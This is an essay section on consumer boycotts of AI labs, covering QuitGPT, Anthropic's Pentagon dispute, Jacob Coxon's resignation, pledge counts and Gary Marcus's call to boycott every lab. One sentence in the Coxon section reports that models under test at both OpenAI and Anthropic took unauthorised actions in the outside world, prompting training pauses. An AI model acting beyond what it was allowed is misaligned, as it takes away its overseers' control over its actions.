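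Anthropic's defenders answer that the race would exist anyway. One wrote on LessWrong that if Anthropic disappeared, investors would fund other labs to do the same research, and those labs would lobby harder against regulation and take fewer precautions. Another argued that when people who worry about AI avoid working on capabilities, the main result is that less worried people do the work instead. That argument applies to employees, not customers, because subscribing doesn't change how careful a lab's staff are.

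Switching subscriptions can also change how close the race between labs is. In 2024, moving a subscription from OpenAI to Anthropic helped a smaller company catch up. If close competition makes labs cut corners, that was a drawback of switching, even if Anthropic was the more careful of the two. Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI, so the same switch widens its lead. A lab with a comfortable lead could slow down without losing it, but a lab that is falling behind might take bigger risks to stay competitive. Nobody in the threads offered evidence on which effect is larger.

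### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he had quit. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

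Two senior employees of Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, confirmed that people there believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that employees are more worried the more senior they are. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

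Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares vested. That makes it hard to accuse him of acting for money, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped Anthropic's staff justify pushing ahead.

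Coxon's account supports people who think the two companies differ, since he found that Anthropic's staff took the danger more seriously. But it also gives them less reason to care about the difference. Customers are more willing to pay Anthropic because its staff understand the risk, and Coxon's complaint is that they build the technology anyway. The two companies' recent conduct also looks similar. Models that each was testing have taken unauthorised actions in the outside world, and both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated.

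Cousineau's reasoning in 2024 implies that an outsider should listen when well-informed people who share their worries give a warning. One researcher leaving after four months is a weaker signal than the loss of a safety team and both its leaders. But Hubinger and Marks, who still work at Anthropic, confirmed much of the warning. They presumably think their work there is worthwhile, which is close to Carlsmith's argument about his job, though neither settles whether customers should pay.

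### Why few people cancel Claude over safety

Anthropic went public on 19 November. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters that day, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) and AFP's *'We don’t want to die': protesters slam Claude creator Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Coxon was there, and police arrested about four protesters. Some protesters called on AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor. People can support that demand whether or not they pay for Claude.

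Police also arrested at least four people at Nasdaq's building in New York, during a protest that was mostly about other issues. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes organisers who feared that pension funds would lose money when the AI bubble burst, and protesters who objected to military use of Claude.

Nobody in the AI safety community seems to have written a post about leaving Claude like adekcz's about leaving ChatGPT. Claude did lose subscribers in August 2026, but Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) attributed the cancellations to a system that put hidden marks in Claude's output.

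One likely reason is that disappointed Claude users have no obviously better lab to go to. In 2024 people could leave OpenAI for a company they trusted more and lose almost nothing. Someone who leaves Anthropic now can return to OpenAI, whose record they disliked, or try Google. McCluskey thought Google's AI lab, DeepMind, was relatively ethical, but suspected that other parts of Google deserved a boycott. The other options are free accounts and open models, but researchers who use agents would lose much more by switching to those now than in 2024. Also, most critics who think every frontier lab is reckless had never paid for Claude, so they had no subscription to cancel.

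The community's ties to Anthropic may also make people slower to leave the company. Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, both went to work there. In February 2026, Laing doubted that Open Philanthropy could fund a boycott of ChatGPT, because of its conflict of interest over Anthropic. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour. A $20 subscription creates much less of a conflict than shares do, but many of the people whose judgement subscribers rely on have friends or colleagues at Anthropic, or money invested in it.

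## Organised boycotts, from forum proposals to QuitGPT

Most people who cancelled their OpenAI subscriptions in 2024 did so alone, at different times and for different reasons, so OpenAI could count the lost subscriptions but couldn't tell what would have kept those customers. Boycott organisers can tell a company what it would need to do to keep its customers. They can also recruit people who never read LessWrong, give journalists a story, and promise to end the boycott if the company meets their demands.

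In June 2024 one of Peter McCluskey's readers proposed a campaign of this kind. The reader supported McCluskey's own cancellation, but wanted a large boycott with a fixed length, perhaps a month, and a list of specific grievances. A well-known person or organisation would lead it, with a plan for recruiting people and reaching the press. The reader expected the message to matter far more than the lost revenue, and so thought a short boycott would keep most of the benefit and burden the participants less.

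If a million subscribers stopped paying for a month, OpenAI would lose $20 million, compared with $240 million if they stopped for a year. Most of the press coverage would probably come in the first week either way. But OpenAI would know when a one-month boycott would end, and could wait it out unless the organisers could repeat it.

The LessWrong petition that let each signer set their own terms had a different weakness. Signers might all set different conditions, and then OpenAI could not end the boycott by meeting any one of them.

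A writer on the EA Forum made a more ambitious argument the same year. The writer thought OpenAI had "defected" by recruiting researchers to build safe AI and then pushing the safety researchers out, and that the company was weaker than it looked. OpenAI expected to lose $5 billion that year and needed new money from investors at least every ten months. Many groups already had complaints about the company, over personal data, polluting data centres, lost jobs and deepfakes. The writer argued that OpenAI would fail if these groups worked together. Investors would then sell their stakes in other AI companies, and campaigners could use the slump to get laws passed to restrict the technology.

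The writer was right that OpenAI depended on investors, but the company went on raising money for two more years. The later steps of the argument look weaker. This November, Anthropic raised $81 billion on the stock market while OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion, so investors can evidently lose patience with one lab and still fund another. Nobody knows whether OpenAI's collapse would set off a crash, because OpenAI hasn't had to shrink.

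### A campaign about politics

QuitGPT, the first mass boycott of a frontier lab, grew out of anger about American politics. Its organisers described how it began in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely. They started after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had donated to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. Each gave $12.5 million, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The organisers' first Instagram post about it got 20 million views.

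In early February QuitGPT had a long list of other complaints. US immigration authorities were screening job applicants with a tool that ran on GPT-4. OpenAI was the top spender behind a fund of more than $125 million that attacked politicians who wanted to regulate AI. The list also covered users who became psychotic or emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, the arrival of ads, the environmental cost of data centres and the company's retreat from its nonprofit mission. The organisers didn't list human extinction, and the closest they came was to mention employees who had quit over the leadership's recklessness.

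The campaign demanded that OpenAI's executives commit to ending all donations to Trump, the Republicans and the technology industry's political fund, and would stop when they did. By the time of the Psst.org interview, the organisers no longer mentioned Republicans in general. They had also demanded that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and they wanted proof.

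OpenAI could meet these demands without giving up its business, which makes them good demands for a boycott but a poor fit for people worried about existential risk. An end to the political spending might help AI regulation pass. But OpenAI could do everything QuitGPT asked and still train more powerful models as fast as before, and its customers would then have no reason to stay away. Michael Dickens wouldn't discourage anyone from boycotting ChatGPT, because he thinks lower revenue for OpenAI is good for the world. On his view, the boycott does more good the longer OpenAI refuses the demands.

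### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

QuitGPT grew much faster after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that did not at first involve OpenAI. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes" or lose the contract. Dario Amodei refused, because Anthropic would not allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

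The Pentagon dropped Anthropic on Friday 27 February. Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out the company's technology within six months, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually gives to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later Sam Altman, who had earlier sided with Anthropic, announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users accusing OpenAI of opportunism and posting guides to moving from ChatGPT to Claude.

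People disagreed about what OpenAI had accepted. Altman said the agreement contained the protections Anthropic had asked for, including human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) also described the two companies' limits as similar. In a statement quoted in Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026), QuitGPT's organisers replied that OpenAI had agreed to "any lawful purpose", including killer robots.

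Both descriptions could be partly true. Altman wrote that existing law and policy already reflected OpenAI's principles, but limits that depend on the law can change if the law changes. Anthropic had wanted legal guarantees, according to Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). If the Pentagon gave OpenAI within hours what it had just refused Anthropic, customers had good reason to ask whether the terms were the same.

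Anthropic was still willing to work with the military. An EA Forum commenter pointed out that in December it had agreed to let the government use its systems for missile and cyber defence, and Amodei said he was still open to working within his limits. The dispute had little to do with how fast either company was building more powerful AI. For people wondering whether to trust Anthropic, it was mainly evidence that the company would keep to a stated limit when this cost it money. The contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, but the supply-chain label could have cost it much more.

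### What happened in the app stores

Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on Saturday 28 February. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, by Lee (2026) of the data firm Sensor Tower, gives the most detailed figures. That Saturday, almost four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as the day before, and its one-star reviews rose by 775%. On 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions grew by 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday, so some of the new users were paying.

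ChatGPT's user numbers hardly changed. Its daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday, but some of that was probably a normal weekend dip, since Sunday's number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

Claude had also been climbing before the dispute. Lee puts it at 124th in the store on 28 January. It entered the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. An app's rank mostly reflects recent downloads, so a small app can reach the top if enough people download it in one weekend.

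### What the pledges counted

In February QuitGPT's organisers said that more than 17,000 people had pledged on its website that they had cancelled or would cancel their subscriptions. TechRadar noted that this was hard to check. Within weeks the campaign was claiming more than a million supporters, partly because it had changed what it counted. On 3 February its website counted people who "have joined the boycott". By 17 February it counted people who had "taken action", which, according to a footnote, included sharing the campaign on social media.

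The total kept rising until at least May. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* put it at four million in June, slightly below the figure the organisers had given Psst.org.

| Date in 2026 | Number claimed | What counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | Pledging to cancel, or having done so | TechRadar |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancelling, signing up or sharing messages | Farrant |
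| Early March | 2.5 million | Cancelling, pledging to stop or sharing the news | Fox 4 |
| By May | 4.5 million | Joining through social media or the petition | *Raving Against the Machine* |
| June | 4 million | Signatures, share counts and app usage data | Tom's Guide |

Andreas Jessen, who had asked on the EA Forum about free accounts, noticed the problem in February. Visitors to the website could tick several boxes, only one of which was for cancelling a subscription, and the total seemed to include anyone who had ticked any box. He wanted to know how many people had stopped paying.

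Some journalists overlooked the distinction. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* repeated a claim that 2.5 million users had already left. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* put paid cancellations alone at 1.5 million. The organisers' own estimate, in the Psst.org interview, was just over 200,000, or about one cancellation for every 22 people in their total. Psst.org had not verified the estimate.

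### What the boycott cost OpenAI

The organisers also estimated that those 200,000 cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. At $240 each, the lost subscriptions are worth $48 million a year, so the organisers seem to have multiplied this by about 31 to reflect what investors pay for each dollar of revenue. The company itself loses far less than $1.5 billion. At the $336 per subscriber in the worked example for 2026, it loses $67 million, which would cover a little over seven hours of its spending in the third quarter.

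In March, the writer Alberto estimated the effect of a larger number of people leaving in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* If ten million people left and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers who paid it $10 million a month in total, about 0.4% of its 2026 revenue target.

OpenAI was losing market share well before the boycott. ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Over roughly the same period, Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Elon Musk's Grok rose from 1.6% to 15.2%, according to figures published by Fortune (2026). QuitGPT advises people not to use Grok, so politics can't explain much of that shift.

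ChatGPT was still gaining users because the whole market was growing. It had about 900 million weekly users when the boycott took off and 1.2 billion by September. QuitGPT has claimed at most 4.5 million supporters, most of whom may never have cancelled anything. ChatGPT's increase was 67 times that number, which is less than 0.4% of its users in September. A reader of *Why not just boycott LLMs?* had guessed a range starting at 1% of users, which would be 12 million people.

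The best evidence on paying customers comes from YipitData, a firm that tracks subscriptions through emailed receipts. Among people paying only for ChatGPT at the end of 2025, 80.4% were still paying six months later. Among those paying for both ChatGPT and Claude, 72.5% kept ChatGPT. About a quarter of the second group ended up with Claude alone, and only 5% with ChatGPT alone.

People who already knew Claude were therefore more willing to leave ChatGPT. But they made up less than 6% of the sample, and some of them probably just preferred Claude's models. The first group shows how many customers OpenAI loses anyway. If a fifth of its 50 million subscribers left in six months, QuitGPT's 200,000 would be 2% of the roughly ten million who left.

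A boycott can take more money from a company by persuading an institution than by persuading individuals. At the University of Edinburgh, one supporter collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year. The contract is worth about as much as 4,200 standard subscriptions, or more than eight for each person who signed.

OpenAI hadn't publicly responded to the campaign when TechRadar covered it in February. Brockman told Wired that he had donated to support the AI industry as a whole and was on "Team Humanity". Altman defended the Pentagon deal at length. The organisers say he later told staff that he had handled it badly, and they credit public pressure. Pressure from employees could explain this equally well, and admitting a mistake wasn't one of the organisers' demands. The boycott was still going in June, so by the organisers' rule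 OpenAI hadn't met their demands.

### The EA Forum debates Bregman's appeal

Two days before the Pentagon deal, Nick Laing posted an appeal by Rutger Bregman on the EA Forum. Bregman compared the moment to the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, which targeted one company in one city and broke segregation on public transport a year later. He argued that ChatGPT was a similarly good target because OpenAI was losing money, investors were watching its subscriber numbers closely, and switching to an equally good product took ten seconds.

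Laing thought that even a 5% chance of harming OpenAI or pushing it to reform might justify some effort, or even some of the movement's money. But QuitGPT already existed and was growing quickly, so the value of a donation depended on how much it raised the chance of success. If $1 million raised that chance from 5% to 6%, success would have to be worth $100 million to justify the donation, compared with $20 million if the donation were responsible for the whole 5%. Success would also have to mean something better than OpenAI's customers moving to Google.

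Dickens thought Bregman's case was weak, but didn't dispute the conclusion. Bregman had said that the successful boycotts in history all picked a single vulnerable target, but gave only one example and no evidence that the boycott had caused the change. Another commenter recalled a post arguing that people can justify almost anything by choosing the right social movement from history. Laing conceded the point and changed "strong" to "decent" in the title.

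The Montgomery example is even weaker than Dickens suggested. The city's buses desegregated after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against segregation in a lawsuit that ran alongside the boycott. Black passengers also made up about three-quarters of the bus company's riders before the boycott, and no campaign against ChatGPT has come near that share of its customers.

Laing replied that activists generally know that picking one thing to win works. David Manheim answered that activists have reasons to believe this whether or not it is true. Laing then described a three-year campaign, led by Laing's wife, to ban spirits sold in 15-cent plastic sachets in the Gulu district of northern Uganda. Churches, mosques, charities and local officials worked together to get a law passed, and the cheapest alcohol there now costs twice as much. No other district did the same, so the campaign very likely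 caused the ban. Because it succeeded by changing the law rather than by asking drinkers to stop buying, it is better evidence for lobbying than for a boycott.

Bregman gave more examples in *Quit ChatGPT* (The Guardian, March 2026), including the Nestlé boycott that began in 1977 and the Bud Light boycott of 2023. He wrote that they were narrow and easy, and that customers had plenty of alternatives. He concluded that boycotts succeed when anyone can take part on a Tuesday afternoon by buying a different coffee or beer. But he still chose successes as his examples, and a fair test would include narrow, easy boycotts that failed. Nestlé also took seven years to agree to the campaigners' terms, which is a long time for someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade.

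In a 2008 study of both failed and successful boycotts of American companies, the sociologist Brayden King found that a company was more likely to give in when the boycott got a lot of press attention and when the company's sales or reputation had already been falling. King has argued that companies usually worry more about their reputation than about lost sales. This supports the reader who told McCluskey in 2024 that the message would matter more than the money. It also helps explain why organisers publish the largest number they can defend.

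By King's standards QuitGPT had good prospects, because newspapers on several continents covered it and OpenAI was losing market share. But OpenAI stood to lose a government contract that its chief executive had publicly defended, so giving in would have been expensive and embarrassing.

Alberto also cites an experiment on social norms that Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018. Groups of about 20 people settled on a convention, and then a few participants who were secretly working with the researchers pushed for a new one. They failed when they made up less than a quarter of the group, but at a quarter everyone switched. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would now be 300 million people. As Alberto acknowledges, the threshold may be lower for a product. In the experiment, people did better by agreeing with one another, whereas someone can use Claude perfectly well while all their friends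 use ChatGPT.

### Whether to mention Trump

One EA Forum reader, David_R, found Bregman convincing but disliked that both he and QuitGPT opened with Brockman's donation. David_R also strongly disliked Trump's movement, but thought this opening made the case more partisan than necessary, since OpenAI's willingness to help authoritarians was also part of it. Another user, titotal, replied that Trump was unpopular in the United States and even more so in the rest of the West. titotal argued that people need a motive to keep up a boycott, and that an appeal designed to avoid offending anyone wouldn't give them one.

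titotal is probably right about recruiting customers. A partisan appeal that persuades 4% of Trump's opponents and none of his supporters recruits more people than a neutral one that persuades 1% of everybody, as long as his opponents are more than a quarter of the audience. But the AI safety community mostly wants laws and treaties, and in the United States those need Republican votes. A campaign that leads people to think of criticism of OpenAI as opposition to Trump could make those votes harder to get. Nobody in the thread had evidence on how large this effect would be.

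Laing's post scored 101 on the forum. The 2024 post arguing that OpenAI would fail under pressure scored 19 and drew one comment. The scores don't measure how much the community's support for boycotts changed, because some users' votes count for more than others' and readers also upvote posts they find interesting or timely. Laing's post appeared in the week of the Pentagon dispute. Dickens's sceptical comment scored 22.

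Upvoting also requires no sacrifice. Hazem Hassan's comment about switching to Claude, one of the few in the thread to report a cancellation, scored 2. Hassan wasn't particularly convinced by Bregman's reasoning. Hassan wrote that seeing the idea so often, in the post and in statements by Anthropic and Altman, had probably prompted the switch, and admitted that this wasn't very rational. This is only one person's account, but it is how a campaign built on publicity is meant to work. Laing disclosed that OneDay Health, Laing's own health charity, still used an OpenAI model, with free credits from the company.

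### Gary Marcus's call to boycott every lab

QuitGPT recommends Claude and Gemini as alternatives, along with smaller and open-source chatbots. A boycott meant to slow down AI has to cover every lab. If all 200,000 people who cancelled had bought Claude Pro, $48 million a year would have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the industry would have had just as much to spend on new models.

On 9 September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, proposed a boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He was responding to Evan Hubinger's public agreement with the warning Jacob Coxon gave on leaving Anthropic. Marcus argued that the labs were knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the government, which he thought was too close to the industry, had a serious plan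 for the risks. He had testified to the US Senate in 2023 and come away optimistic, but had since lost faith.

Marcus doesn't share the community's main fear, that AI could kill everyone, because he thinks people are too resilient and too widely spread. He worries about lesser catastrophes, such as pathogens designed with AI, wars started by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks the models are dangerous because they are unreliable, not because they are too clever, and that companies have given them internet access anyway.

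He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, what he calls incorrigible AI, by which he means AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. (Safety researchers usually use the word for AI that resists correction.) He would lift the boycott if the labs got their "house in order", and suggests they may have to return to deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. This would make AI easier to test, but it wouldn't be enough to make it safe, because a deterministic system can give the same wrong answer every time.

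His boycott would be much harder to join than QuitGPT, because it leaves no other frontier lab to switch to. It also sets no condition that a single company could meet to win its customers back. If Anthropic made its models far more reliable next year, should people start paying it again, or wait for OpenAI and Google to do the same? If they wait, no lab gains anything by improving first.

It would, however, reduce the labs' combined revenue, which is an advantage for people who want to slow AI down. If it attracted only 20,000 subscribers, a tenth of QuitGPT's estimate, the labs would lose $4.8 million a year between them, whereas 200,000 people moving from ChatGPT to Claude would cost them nothing in total. That loss is still tiny for companies of this size, so even this boycott would depend on publicity.

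Marcus expected people to object that China would carry on regardless, and answered that it was time to make a deal with China. Only governments can make such a deal. A boycott might show politicians that voters care, but it would reduce American labs' revenue straight away, while a deal could take years. Marcus describes the boycott as a last resort, and leans towards it because he doubts that the government will act.

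LessWrong users had already argued about how wide a boycott should be. One thought that customers boycotting a company would be less effective than everyone who knows an AI developer treating the work as shameful. Another replied that far more people use the big technology companies' products than know an AI developer, and that switching browsers or search engines is easier than shunning a friend. This user wrote that the AI race would end overnight if those companies' revenue collapsed.

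That is probably true, but the collapse is very unlikely. The marketing expert Scott Galloway started a similar campaign this year, Resist and Unsubscribe, against several large technology companies. Lucy Atkinson, who studies advertising at the University of Texas at Austin, doubted it would work because people rely on those companies for many everyday things. Galloway later narrowed the campaign to ChatGPT, partly because of QuitGPT's example.

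The AI safety community doesn't seem to have published any substantial reply to Marcus. Many of its members would agree with him that the labs have no adequate plan, and some of those people now use Claude every day.
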